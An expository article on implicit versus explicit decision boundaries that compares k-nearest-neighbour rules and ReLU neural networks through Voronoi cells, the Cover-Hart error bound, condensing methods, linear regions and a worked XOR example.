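# Implicit and explicit decision boundaries: nearest-neighbour rules, trained neural networks, and why learned boundaries are hard to read

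## What a decision boundary is, and what makes one implicit or explicit

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam". Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one class to another. A nearest-neighbour rule classifies an input by looking up similar stored examples, without using a description of the boundary, so people call its boundary implicit. A neural network evaluates a formula whose numbers a training algorithm has adjusted. Whether this formula makes the network's boundary explicit depends on which of several things one means by "explicit".

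### Inputs as points

We can speak of a boundary only if we treat inputs as points in a space. A feature is a number that describes an input, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. An input with *m* features is a point with *m* coordinates. Two features give a plane, while a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. McGill University's *Instance-based Learning*, a chapter of lecture notes, defines a two-class classifier as a division of the space into a positive set and a negative set. These sets are the decision regions. Points that belong to neither lie on the boundary, where the classifier makes no prediction unless someone adds a convention for ties. The boundary is usually a curve in the plane and a surface in three dimensions. In higher dimensions, people still call it a surface.

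A supervised learning algorithm derives the division from a training set, a collection of inputs that each have a label, the class someone assigned to them. The algorithm must use these examples to assign a label to every other point in the space. Researchers then check the result on test examples that they kept out of training. Because the training set is finite and the space is infinite, nearly all of the boundary runs through regions that contain no data.

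There is a limit to how accurate a decision boundary can be. If we knew the probability that an input with given features is positive, the best rule would be to predict "positive" when that probability exceeds one half and "negative" when it is lower. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier, and its boundary is the set of inputs where the probability is exactly one half. Even this classifier makes mistakes. If 30 per cent of patients with a certain blood reading are ill, it predicts "healthy" for all of them and is wrong for 30 per cent, and no classifier that uses only the reading can do better.

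Sontag's *Nearest neighbor methods* reproduces a textbook figure that illustrates the size of the gap. The data are artificial, so the Bayes boundary can be computed, and it errs on 21.0 per cent of cases. A majority vote among the seven nearest training examples errs on 22.5 per cent of test cases. On the training examples it errs on only 14.5 per cent, below the optimal 21.0 per cent, because each training example counts among its own seven neighbours. With real data nobody knows the underlying probabilities, so the Bayes boundary serves as a theoretical benchmark.

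### Three classifiers

The simplest classifier to picture is a linear one. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant and looks at the sign of the total. With two features, as lecture notes from Dalhousie University put it, the boundary is the line

w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0,

with the positive region on one side and the negative region on the other. Three numbers settle the label of every point in the plane. The training data seldom settle the three numbers, though. If one line separates the classes, many others usually do as well, and a further principle has to choose among them, for instance a preference for the line that stays farthest from any data point.

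The *k*-nearest-neighbour rule (*k*-NN) stores the training set and does no fitting. To label a new input, it measures the distance from that input to the stored examples and returns the majority label of the *k* closest. With *k* = 1 (1-NN), it returns the label of the single closest example. According to notes from the University of Milan, 1-NN gives every training example its own label, since the closest stored example to a training input is that input itself.

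A neural network is made of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero: σ(t) = max{0, t}. Units come in layers, each feeding the next. In the notation of *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), the outputs of layer *l* are

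h⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the input, W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the layer's weights and b⁽ˡ⁾ its biases. A last weighted sum, without ReLU, gives the output. For two classes one can read the answer off the sign of that output, and the boundary is then the set of inputs where it equals zero. The ReLU step matters a great deal. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without it the whole stack would amount to a linear classifier.

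Training sets the weights, which start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the labels, and calculus gives the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, often many thousands of times. The draft textbook chapter *Feedforward Deep Networks* describes the stochastic version, which updates the weights after each training example. No one specifies what the units in the middle layers should compute. Their role has to emerge during learning, which is why those layers are called hidden, according to lecture notes from Columbia University.

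### Three meanings of "explicit"

The McGill chapter remarks that every supervised method partitions the input space "either explicitly or implicitly". This distinction is hard to apply because an "explicit boundary" can mean a formula to evaluate, a surface described piece by piece, or a rule that a person can read.

Take the formula. A linear classifier has one, and so does a network. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, quote a standard textbook that fits a complete ReLU network with one hidden layer on a single line:

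f(x) = wᵀ max{0, Wᵀx + c} + b.

A trained neural network computes a number from its weights and an input. A nearest-neighbour rule can, in a way, also be written as a formula. Duke University's *Nearest Neighbor Predictors* (2021) writes 1-NN as h(x) = y_ν(x), where ν(x) is the index *n* that minimises the distance between x and the stored example xₙ. Finding that index means searching the training set, so the formula is a procedure written in mathematical notation. It contains every stored example and gets longer whenever someone adds one. The line between a formula and a procedure is not perfectly sharp, since evaluating a network is a procedure too. The firmer difference is that, after training, a network keeps a fixed number of weights and can discard the examples, whereas *k*-NN keeps the examples and has no weights.

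A formula can define a decision boundary, but finding the boundary's points takes further work. For a line, we solve the equation for x₂ and draw the result. For 1-NN in the plane, we can also list the boundary, which consists of edges between Voronoi cells, the regions closer to one stored example than to any other. Beyond a handful of dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to build the full diagram of cells, so the Duke notes call it "a purely conceptual construction". The nearest-neighbour rule works without the diagram because, as Sontag says, it "does not explicitly compute decision boundaries".

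A ReLU network is similar. Its boundary is a union of flat pieces, at most one for each region of inputs where the network reduces to a single linear formula. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each piece is simple, and that the difficulty comes from how many there are and how they fit together. In principle one could list the pieces, but nobody does so for a large network.

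People in computer graphics do need the surface itself, and they usually call a network's boundary an *implicit* surface. In *Occupancy Networks*, Mescheder, Oechsle and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify points in space as inside or outside an object, so that the decision boundary is the object's surface. To display the object, they still had to extract that surface as a mesh. Their program evaluates the network on a coarse grid, usually with 32 points a side, and finds the cells whose corners get different answers. It divides each of those cells into eight, evaluates the new corners, and repeats until the resolution is fine enough for a standard routine to build a mesh of triangles through the cells. This takes about three seconds per object. The method converges on the correct mesh if the starting grid has a point in every separate part of the inside and the outside, but it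 can miss a part that lies between grid points. These inputs have only three coordinates; in the 784 dimensions of a small grey image, a grid with just two values per axis would have about 10²³⁶ points. The graphics usage is still current. For example, *Deep Learning Approaches for 3D Medical Scene Completion* (Khaled, 2026) uses "implicit models" to mean those that represent a shape as a network's decision boundary.

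That leaves the readable rule, a statement of which inputs get which class that a person can check without running the classifier. *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* (Kirsh, 2009) describes a similar usage in psychology, where explicit knowledge is what someone can put into words. A linear classifier with a few features has such a rule. For example, "positive when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5" describes one completely, and a reader can see that raising either feature never turns a positive into a negative. With ten thousand features the rule is tedious to read, but each weight still has the same effect everywhere, so a reader can go through them one at a time.

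A network's formula gives the answer for any input, but a reader can learn very little from it about which inputs are positive, because the effect of a weight in an early layer depends on which later units are above zero. A patient reader can work out the rule by hand for a network with two hidden units, but with millions of units, trying to find a rule that people can read is a research field of its own, called rule extraction. *k*-NN is odd because its rule, "give it the label of the closest example", is easy to understand, yet nobody can tell from it which inputs are positive without having the examples and searching them.

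So a linear classifier is explicit in all of these ways, *k*-NN supplies a procedure, and a network supplies a formula without a readable rule. Calling the network's boundary explicit is accurate for the formula but misleading otherwise, and readers will probably take the word to mean a readable rule. We should call a boundary implicit when a procedure that classifies one input at a time determines it and nobody has written down the surface. By that definition, nearest-neighbour rules and trained networks of any size have implicit boundaries.

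### Four points in the plane

A very small data set is enough to show what is at stake. It has two features and four training examples:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | negative |
| 1 | 1 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | positive |

This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR) because the label is positive when exactly one of the two features is 1. The task is to label the rest of the plane.

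Lecture slides by Kang note that no linear classifier can get all four examples right. If a line separated the positive points from the negative ones, the point halfway between the two positive points, (½, ½), would be on the positive side. But (½, ½) is also halfway between the two negative points, so it would have to be on the negative side too. Any classifier that fits the data therefore needs a boundary that bends or has several parts. It must also assign a class to the centre of the square, and the examples don't determine which one. They don't determine the Bayes-optimal class there either, because that depends on the probabilities from which the examples came, which four points leave largely undetermined.

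Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to this test in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks on a shifted and rescaled version of the four points. Each network had two hidden units and nine adjustable numbers, and the runs differed only in their random starting weights. The loss fell nearly to zero in 296 runs, and the resulting networks formed two families. In the table's coordinates, the typical member of the first family (140 networks) labels a point positive when x₁ and x₂ differ by more than ½. The typical member of the second (156 networks) labels it positive when x₁ + x₂ lies between ½ and 1½. Both rules classify all four points correctly, but they give opposite answers at (½, ½) and disagree over exactly half the area of the square whose corners are the four points.

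A training run was equally likely to end in either family, because the two are mirror images (reflecting the plane left to right and swapping the labels turns each rule into the other) and the random starting weights had the same symmetry. The counts of 140 and 156 are consistent with equal odds. Each family also contains three types of network whose typical members have different formulas but the same boundary. In one type, the output keeps growing on both sides as one moves away from the boundary, while in another it levels off on one side. These differences in formula don't change the label of any point.

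Larger networks show the same freedom. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues repeatedly trained image classifiers from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared how pairs of runs labelled points on planes through three training images. For ResNet-18, a common design, test accuracy was 95.3 per cent and two runs agreed on 83.7 per cent of the points. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 4.7 per cent of the test images can disagree on at most 9.4 per cent of them, so the disagreement of about 16 per cent on the planes is higher than any the test set could have shown. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most points on such a plane are blends of photographs that no camera would produce. Somepalli and colleagues stress how similar the runs are, especially for wide networks.

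Models can also disagree on real inputs. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) uses the term churn for test inputs on which two models differ, and pictures it as the region between their boundaries. Two models can have the same test accuracy and still have high churn if they make mistakes on different inputs. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) points out that when the inputs describe people, a random seed can change how an individual is treated.

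## How a nearest-neighbour rule draws its boundary

The small networks trained on the four points ended with different boundaries because they started from different random weights. With a nearest-neighbour rule, however, the stored examples, the distance, the number *k* and the convention for ties fully determine the class of every point in the plane. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the early eleventh century, when Alhazen used it in his *Book of Optics* to explain how people recognise objects by sight. Mathematical analysis of the rule began only in 1951.

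### From a query to a label

Call the input to be classified the query. *k*-NN ranks the *n* stored examples by their distance from it and takes a vote among the first *k*. The usual choice is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Its square is

‖x − a‖² = (x₁ − a₁)² + … + (xₘ − aₘ)²

for a query x and a stored example a with *m* features. Taking the square root would not alter the order, so programs can skip it. For the query (0.8, 0.3) and the four points, the calculation is as follows.

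| Stored example | Label | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | positive | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| (1, 1) | negative | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 |
| (0, 0) | negative | 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | positive | 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 |

1-NN answers "positive". 3-NN answers "negative", by two labels to one.

Comparing each query with every example in a large training set is slow, so people often use approximate search. It is much faster but sometimes returns an example that is not quite the closest, so the resulting boundary can differ slightly from that of the exact rule.

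### Why the 1-NN boundary is made of flat pieces

Take two stored examples, a and b. The points equally far from both satisfy ‖x − a‖² = ‖x − b‖². Multiplying out gives

x·x − 2a·x + a·a = x·x − 2b·x + b·b,

where a·x stands for a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ. The term x·x appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2(b − a)·x = b·b − a·a.

This equation is linear, like that of a linear classifier. With two features, it describes the perpendicular bisector of the segment from a to b, the line that crosses the segment's midpoint at a right angle. With more features, it describes a flat surface.

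When there are more than two examples, the Voronoi cell of a consists of the points on a's side of every bisector between a and another example, so it is convex and has flat sides. Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, calls the face that two neighbouring cells share a wall. The 1-NN answer changes only across walls between cells with different labels, so the decision boundary is the union of those walls. Each cell is convex, but several cells with the same label can together form a region with bends, holes or separate parts, which is how 1-NN can fit the four points when no linear classifier can.

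For (0, 0) and (1, 0) the equation becomes 2x₁ = 1, or x₁ = 0.5. The points (0, 1) and (1, 1) have the same bisector, and the two vertical pairs give x₂ = 0.5. The bisectors of the diagonal pairs meet the cells' sides only at the centre, so they add nothing to the boundary. The cells are the four quadrants around (0.5, 0.5). Each side separates a positive example from a negative one, so the boundary consists of the entire lines x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, and 1-NN follows the rule "positive when exactly one coordinate exceeds 0.5". This implicit boundary has a one-line explicit rule because the points are arranged so regularly. At the centre all four examples are equally close, so the answer depends on the convention for ties.

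### What one example changes

Adding an example to the training set can change the 1-NN answer only inside the new example's cell, the region closer to it than to any old example. Suppose someone adds a positive example at (0.5, 0.5). Its bisector with (0, 0) is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, and the other three corners of the square give similar lines. Together the four lines enclose the new cell, a diamond whose corners are the midpoints of the square's sides. The half of the diamond that was negative becomes positive.

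Within the square, 1-NN now labels a point positive when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. One of the two families of networks in the experiment by Theiss, Saxe and colleagues learned this same rule. A negative example at the centre would instead produce the other family's rule within the square, so the two families differ there in the same way as two 1-NN rules with opposite labels for one extra example. Outside the square, 1-NN and the network's rule can give different labels. The point (2, 0.4) is closest to the example at (1, 0), so 1-NN labels it positive, but its coordinates add up to 2.4, so the network's rule labels it negative.

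Deleting an example divides its cell among the neighbouring examples. Deleting (1, 1), for instance, divides the upper right quadrant between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both are positive, so the whole quadrant becomes positive. In general, as Eppstein notes in a proof, deleting an example changes the answer to a query only if that example was the closest to the query and the second closest has a different label.

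A change confined to one cell can still affect a large area. The upper right quadrant has no outer limit, and where examples are sparse, a single example (or a single wrong label) determines the predicted label across a wide region. With *k* greater than 1, adding or deleting an example affects the vote wherever that example is among the *k* nearest. This region is larger than the example's own cell, but the prediction changes only where the vote was close.

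### The number of neighbours

Of the four stored points, the one farthest from a query is always diagonally opposite the closest one and has the same label. 3-NN leaves out the farthest point, so the two points of the other class outvote the closest one. 3-NN therefore has the same boundary as 1-NN but with the labels swapped, and it misclassifies all four training examples. With *k* = 2 or *k* = 4, every vote is a tie.

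Taking more neighbours makes sense when there are many examples near each query, because labels are often noisy and a majority vote depends less on any single label. As *k* grows, small islands around isolated examples disappear and the boundary becomes smoother. With Euclidean distance it still consists of pieces of bisectors, because the set of *k* nearest examples can change only where two examples are equally far away. If *k* grows too large, the vote includes examples that have little to do with the query. At *k* = *n*, every query gets the majority label of the training set, so there is no boundary.

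According to Chen and Shah, people usually choose *k* by trying several values on held-out data. Some methods choose a new *k* for each query. Anava and Levy's method also gives closer neighbours more weight, and it chooses the number of neighbours by balancing label noise against the error from using distant examples. For *n* evenly spaced examples on a line, that number grows in proportion to n^(2/3).

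### The choice of distance

The boundary depends on the choice of distance measure. Suppose the query is a person who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 70 kg, and there are two stored examples.

| Example | Height | Weight | Label | Squared distance, height in metres | Squared distance, height in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80 m | 75 kg | positive | 0 + 25 = 25 | 0 + 25 = 25 |
| B | 1.60 m | 72 kg | negative | 0.04 + 4 = 4.04 | 400 + 4 = 404 |

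With height in metres, B is closer and 1-NN returns "negative", but with height in centimetres, A is closer and it returns "positive". The change of unit tilts the boundary. An extra ten centimetres of height shifts the dividing weight by about 7 grams when height is measured in metres, and by about 67 kilograms when it is measured in centimetres.

Practitioners often divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training set so that units no longer matter. Doing so assumes that every feature should have a similar influence, which is a poor assumption if some features have nothing to do with the class. Distances for other kinds of data can be more elaborate. For example, a program comparing two recordings that change over time may first stretch one to align it with the other. Chen and Shah warn that a bad choice of features and distance can make prediction impossible.

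Metric learning uses the labels to choose the distance. In its simplest form, an algorithm fits a square table of numbers M in the formula

d(x, a)² = (x − a)ᵀM(x − a),

so that examples with the same label tend to be close together and examples with different labels far apart. If M has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, they are weights for the separate features; going from metres to centimetres multiplies the weight on height by 10,000. This distance equals the ordinary one after a linear transformation of the inputs, so the walls between cells stay flat. People also train neural networks to compute the features that the rule compares. The walls are then flat in the learned feature space but usually curved in the space of original inputs.

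Chen and Shah consider it an advantage that the method can show the neighbours behind each answer. Someone who finds wrong answers on held-out data can look up the neighbours responsible, which often hint at how to improve the distance measure. But the neighbours are evidence about only one query at a time, and working out which features were enough to produce an answer can take far more computation than producing it.

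### How close the boundary comes to the best one

In early 1966 a student, Peter Hart, asked Thomas Cover at Stanford whether the nearest-neighbour procedure had any good theoretical properties. Cover and Hart (1967) answered in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* by comparing the rule with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for the given features.

Let p be the probability that an input at some point x is positive. At that point the best classifier errs with probability r, the smaller of p and 1 − p, and its overall error R is the average of r over all inputs. Now let the training set grow. The closest stored example gets so near to x that its label, too, is positive with a probability of almost exactly p. 1-NN makes a mistake when the two labels differ, which happens with probability

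p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = 2r(1 − r).

Averaging this over all inputs gives at most 2R(1 − R), because the average of r² can't be smaller than R². In the long run, therefore,

R ≤ error of 1-NN ≤ 2R(1 − R).

If R is 0.10, the long-run error of 1-NN is at most 0.18. It reaches 0.18 when every input has 10 per cent label noise. If instead the label is a coin toss for one input in five and noise-free for the rest, R is still 0.10, but the error of 1-NN is also 0.10, because any rule is wrong half the time on a coin toss. If no labels are noisy, R and the long-run error of 1-NN are both zero.

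Cover and Hart's proof required p to vary continuously at almost every point, or a similar condition. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave a short proof that the bound holds for every distribution of inputs with a finite number of numerical features. The bound still applies only in the limit as the training set grows, so the error with a particular training set can be higher.

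The factor of almost two comes from relying on a single noisy label. For the patients of whom 30 per cent are ill, the best possible error is 30 per cent, but in the limit 1-NN errs on 42 per cent of them and 3-NN on about 39 per cent. For the error to fall to R in general, *k* has to grow without limit, which averages out the noise, while *k*/*n* shrinks to zero, which keeps the neighbours close to the query. Setting *k* near the square root of *n* satisfies both conditions. With a million examples, the vote then includes about a thousand labels, drawn from the nearest 0.1 per cent of the data.

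These results leave open how fast the error falls. In *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta derived a bound for any number of examples by identifying where the vote is unreliable. The *k* nearest examples lie roughly in the ball around the query that contains a fraction *k*/*n* of all inputs. The share of positives among *k* labels fluctuates by about 1/√*k* around the average of p in that ball. If the average is farther than this from one half, and on the correct side, the vote will probably agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta call the remaining inputs the effective boundary. With high probability, *k*-NN disagrees with the optimal classifier on no more than the share of inputs that fall there, plus a small term, however erratically p behaves far from one half. A matching lower bound shows that *k*-NN cannot do much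 better in a similar zone.

The bound also implies that narrowing the doubtful zone takes more examples when there are more features. Suppose p changes at a limited rate with distance and the inputs fill all *m* dimensions. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's formulas then give a best *k* that grows as n^(2/(m+2)) and a doubtful zone containing the inputs for which p is within about n^(−1/(m+2)) of one half, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving that margin takes 8 times as many examples with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten.

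If few inputs have a p near one half, the error falls faster, at a rate that no other method can beat under the same assumptions. For a real data set, though, the chance that an input falls near the boundary is hard to estimate. Chen and Shah consider this a serious practical weakness, because someone planning a medical study can't use the theory to decide how many patients to recruit.

### Which stored examples matter

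Many stored examples have no effect on the boundary. With a single feature, negative examples at 0, 1 and 2, and positive examples at 5, 6 and 7, the 1-NN boundary is the point 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5. Removing the other four examples would not change any answer. Bremner, Demaine and colleagues state the general rule for the plane in *Output-Sensitive Algorithms for Computing Nearest-Neighbour Decision Boundaries*. If all the cells bordering an example's cell have the same label as the example, removing that example does not change the boundary. Voronoi condensing removes every such example, and those that remain are called border points.

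Eppstein's deliberately rough estimate for smooth boundaries is that about n^((m−1)/m) of *n* examples with *m* features are border points. Ignoring constants, that would be 100 out of 10,000 examples with two features, but nearly 4,000 with ten. All four points are border points.

An older method, Hart's condensing, is meant only to find a subset on which 1-NN classifies every training example correctly, so the boundary may move. It begins with one example and goes through the others in some order, adding each one that 1-NN on the current subset mislabels. It repeats these passes until one adds nothing. On the six examples above, starting at 0 and going upwards keeps 0 and 5, which puts the boundary at 2.5. Starting at 7 and going downwards keeps 7 and 2, which puts it at 4.5. 1-NN classifies all six examples correctly with either subset, but it labels every input between 2.5 and 4.5 differently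 depending on which subset it uses.

Flores-Velazco and Mount (2019), in *Guarantees on Nearest-Neighbor Condensation heuristics*, list this dependence on order as a drawback of Hart's method, along with a running time that can grow with the cube of *n*. Finding the smallest subset that classifies all training examples correctly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Practical methods therefore look for a small subset, which may not be the smallest. On 10,000 points in the plane, with one class inside a disc and the other outside, four methods that don't depend on order kept between 222 and 272 points. Another method, with a worst-case guarantee, kept more than 90 per cent of the points.

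### Computing the boundary explicitly

Bremner and colleagues find the exact boundary in the plane without first building the whole diagram of cells. They start from any positive example r and any negative example s. They grow a circle that passes through r, moving its centre from r towards s, until it touches a negative example, s′. Then they grow a second circle from s′ towards the centre of the first, until it touches a positive example, r′. The second circle has no negative examples inside it because it lies within the first, and no positive ones because it stops growing at the first it meets. Its centre is therefore equally far from r′ and s′, with no other example closer, so it lies on the decision boundary. Further circles of this kind lead to the remaining border points, and a test shows when none are missing. With *n* examples and *b* border points, the running time is proportional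 to *n* log *b*.

For more features, Eppstein first links all the examples into a tree with the smallest total length. Any link between two differently labelled examples joins two border points. For each border point, the algorithm sets aside the other examples with the same label and finds the cells that now share a wall with its own. The examples in those cells are also border points. Flores-Velazco proved in *Improved Search of Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (2022) that the tree is unnecessary, because the search reaches every border point from any starting example. For a fixed number of features, this reduces the time from the order of n² + nb² to nb².

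Finding the border points is easier than describing the surface. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method for computing probability of failure* (2026) states that the computation needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of features, and uses an approximate set that is faster to compute. The exponential growth generally applies to methods that build the Voronoi diagram. Eppstein's algorithm avoids the diagram and solves on the order of *bn* linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers can solve efficiently even with many variables.

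Each wall of the boundary belongs to a pair of examples, so n examples produce at most n(n − 1)/2 walls. With many features, the number of edges and corners where walls meet can grow much faster. Bremner and colleagues note that the full boundary can have on the order of n^⌈m/2⌉ parts, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of features, m, rounded up. In the worst case, doubling the number of examples multiplies the parts by 4 with three features, by 32 with ten and by 1,024 with twenty. Condensing may not help, because with many features every cell can touch every other, which makes every example a border point.

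One could leave out the corners and describe each wall by its two examples and the condition that no third example is closer. This list defines the boundary completely and stays manageable in size, but it is little more than the training set written out in pairs. One would still have to compare distances to find which side of the boundary a query is on.

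## How a trained network draws its boundary

A trained network doesn't keep its training examples, so the pieces of its boundary come from its units rather than from pairs of examples. In a ReLU network we can compute these pieces exactly, because each unit is either on and passes a positive sum to the next layer, or off and passes zero.

### Flat hinges and bent hinges

A unit switches between on and off at the inputs where its weighted sum is zero. We call this set of inputs the unit's hinge, because the network's formula can change there. For a unit in the first layer, the sum is w·x + b, so the hinge is flat. It is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three.

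A later unit usually has a bent hinge. Suppose the first layer consists of ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), whose hinges are the two axes, and a second-layer unit adds their outputs and subtracts 1. Where both features are positive, the sum is x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the hinge follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where only x₁ is positive, the sum is x₁ − 1 and the hinge follows the vertical line x₁ = 1; where only x₂ is positive, it follows the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where neither is positive, the sum is −1 and there is no hinge. The whole hinge comes up from below to (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1) and continues to the left, with both corners on the first layer's hinges.

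The same thing happens in any ReLU network. Where no earlier unit switches, a later unit's sum is a linear function of the input, so its hinge is flat. The hinge can therefore bend only where it crosses an earlier one. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, point out that a bent hinge can also close on itself or split into separate parts. In one of their examples, with three units in the first layer and one in the second, the second-layer hinge is a ring of six segments.

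With two classes, the decision boundary is where the output is zero, which is where the output unit's hinge would be if a ReLU followed it. The boundary is made of flat pieces and can bend only at the hinges of the hidden units. It can enclose a region or have several separate parts.

### One linear equation per region

An input's on/off pattern is the list of units that are on at that input. Inputs with the same pattern form a linear region. In the example above, the axes divide the plane into four quadrants and the bent hinge cuts three of them in two, which makes seven regions. A region is convex and has flat sides because its points all satisfy the same set of linear inequalities, one for each unit.

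Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, show how to get a region's formula from its pattern. For every unit that is off, replace its row of weights and its bias with zeros. For every unit that is on, leave them alone and drop the ReLU, which has no effect on a positive number. What remains is a weighted sum of weighted sums, and it multiplies out to

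f(x) = v·x + c,

with one v and one c for the whole region. To find the boundary inside the region, solve v·x + c = 0 and keep the part of the solution that lies in the region. If no part does, the region contains no boundary and all its inputs get the same label.

### The four points again

A network with two hidden units is enough for the four points:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5.

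The network's output depends on the features only through their sum, s = x₁ + x₂. The hinges are the parallel lines s = 0 and s = 1, which divide the plane into three bands.

| Region | First unit | Second unit | Formula | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | off | off | −0.5 | none |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | on | off | s − 0.5 | s = 0.5 |
| s > 1 | on | on | s − 2(s − 1) − 0.5 = 1.5 − s | s = 1.5 |

Only three of the two units' four on/off patterns can occur. The second unit can't be on while the first is off, because s would have to be both above 1 and at most 0. Sattelberg and colleagues' network for this problem also has three bands and a fourth pattern that never occurs.

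The output is positive when s lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The output is −0.5 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0.5 at the two positive points, so the network labels all four correctly. One of the two families of networks in the experiment by Theiss, Saxe and colleagues learned this rule.

1-NN also labels the four points correctly, with the lines x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 as its boundary. It labels the whole lower left quarter of the unit square negative, while the network labels the half of that quarter above the diagonal s = 0.5 positive. The upper right quarter is the mirror image. Both classifiers label the other two quarters positive, so they disagree on 25 per cent of the square.

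The point (0.4, 0.4) is at squared distance 0.32 from (0, 0), 0.52 from each positive point and 0.72 from (1, 1), so 1-NN labels it negative. The network's output there is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the network labels it positive. Both features have the same weight, so the network gives the same output at (0.4, 0.4) as at (0, 0.8), which lies close to a positive example. The other family of networks, which labels a point positive when x₁ and x₂ differ by more than ½, also disagrees with 1-NN on a quarter of the square's area, but in the two quadrants where the first family agrees with 1-NN.

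### How the regions fit together

Larger networks have far more regions. One layer of 16 units has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 conceivable patterns, but with four features only 2,517 of them occur, unless the hinges line up in some special way. Gaines and Bi trained small networks on artificial data and listed every region. Those with four layers of 16 units had about 624,000 regions with four features and about 5 million with five.

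Each region nevertheless has few neighbours on average. The simplest case is a single layer with two features, where the hinges are *n* lines. Suppose no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The other lines cut each line into *n* segments, so there are n² segments, and each of them separates two regions. The number of regions is 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. The average number of neighbours is therefore

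2n² / (1 + n + n(n − 1)/2) = 4n² / (n² + n + 2),

which approaches 4 as lines are added but never reaches it. Gaines and Bi proved that the average is at most 2*m* for *m* features in any fully connected ReLU network (one in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before), however wide or deep. The only exceptions are special combinations of weights, which have probability zero if the weights are random. In the network with 5 million regions, the average was 9.80, just under the limit of 10.

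In a Voronoi diagram with many features, by contrast, every cell can touch every other. (The regions of a single layer also form a power diagram, a weighted relative of the Voronoi diagram.) The network's regions are simpler because crossing a side switches one unit, and each new hinge cuts existing regions in two. But 2*m* is only an average, and in three networks trained on real data, the regions that contained training examples tended to have more neighbours. Gaines and Bi do not have a full explanation for this.

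Gaines and Bi also bounded the number of sides that the shortest route between any two regions crosses. Their limit is the same as the one that Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove for straight lines through the input space in *Expressivity Saturation*. A straight line crosses each first-layer hinge at most once, so with *w* units per layer, the first layer cuts it into at most w + 1 pieces. On each piece the sums in the second layer are linear, so each second-layer hinge can cross the piece at most once, which gives at most (w + 1)² pieces. With *L* layers the limit is (w + 1)ᴸ, whatever the number of features. For four layers of 16 units it is 17⁴ = 83,521. The longest of these shortest routes was much shorter, at about 76 crossings with four features and 71 with five, even though the networks with five features had eight times as many regions.

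### Listing the regions

Short routes between regions make it possible to explore them step by step. Gaines and Bi's algorithm starts with any input and records its pattern. The pattern gives one inequality per unit, but many of these follow from the others. For each unit, the algorithm solves a linear program to check whether the inequality forms a side of the region. If it does, switching that unit gives the pattern of a neighbouring region. The algorithm repeats this for each new neighbour until it finds no more. On a network with 128 units and eight features, trained to predict Californian house prices, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions.

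Working region by region repeats a lot of work, because many regions share corners and edges. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, tracks the corners and edges instead. The program takes the units one at a time and computes each unit's sum at every existing corner. If the sum has opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, the hinge crosses that edge, and interpolation gives the exact position of the new corner. An ordinary graphics card can process millions of regions, edges and corners this way in seconds. Above eight features, the method becomes impractical even for small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features.

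Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, also works up from the corners, and recovers the decision boundary by treating the output as one more unit and selecting the parts where the output is zero. The computing time grows moderately with the number of units but exponentially with the number of features. Masden also proved that a list of on/off patterns is not enough to reconstruct the boundary, because two networks can have the same patterns but boundaries that cannot be stretched and bent into each other. One also has to know which regions meet at which corners.

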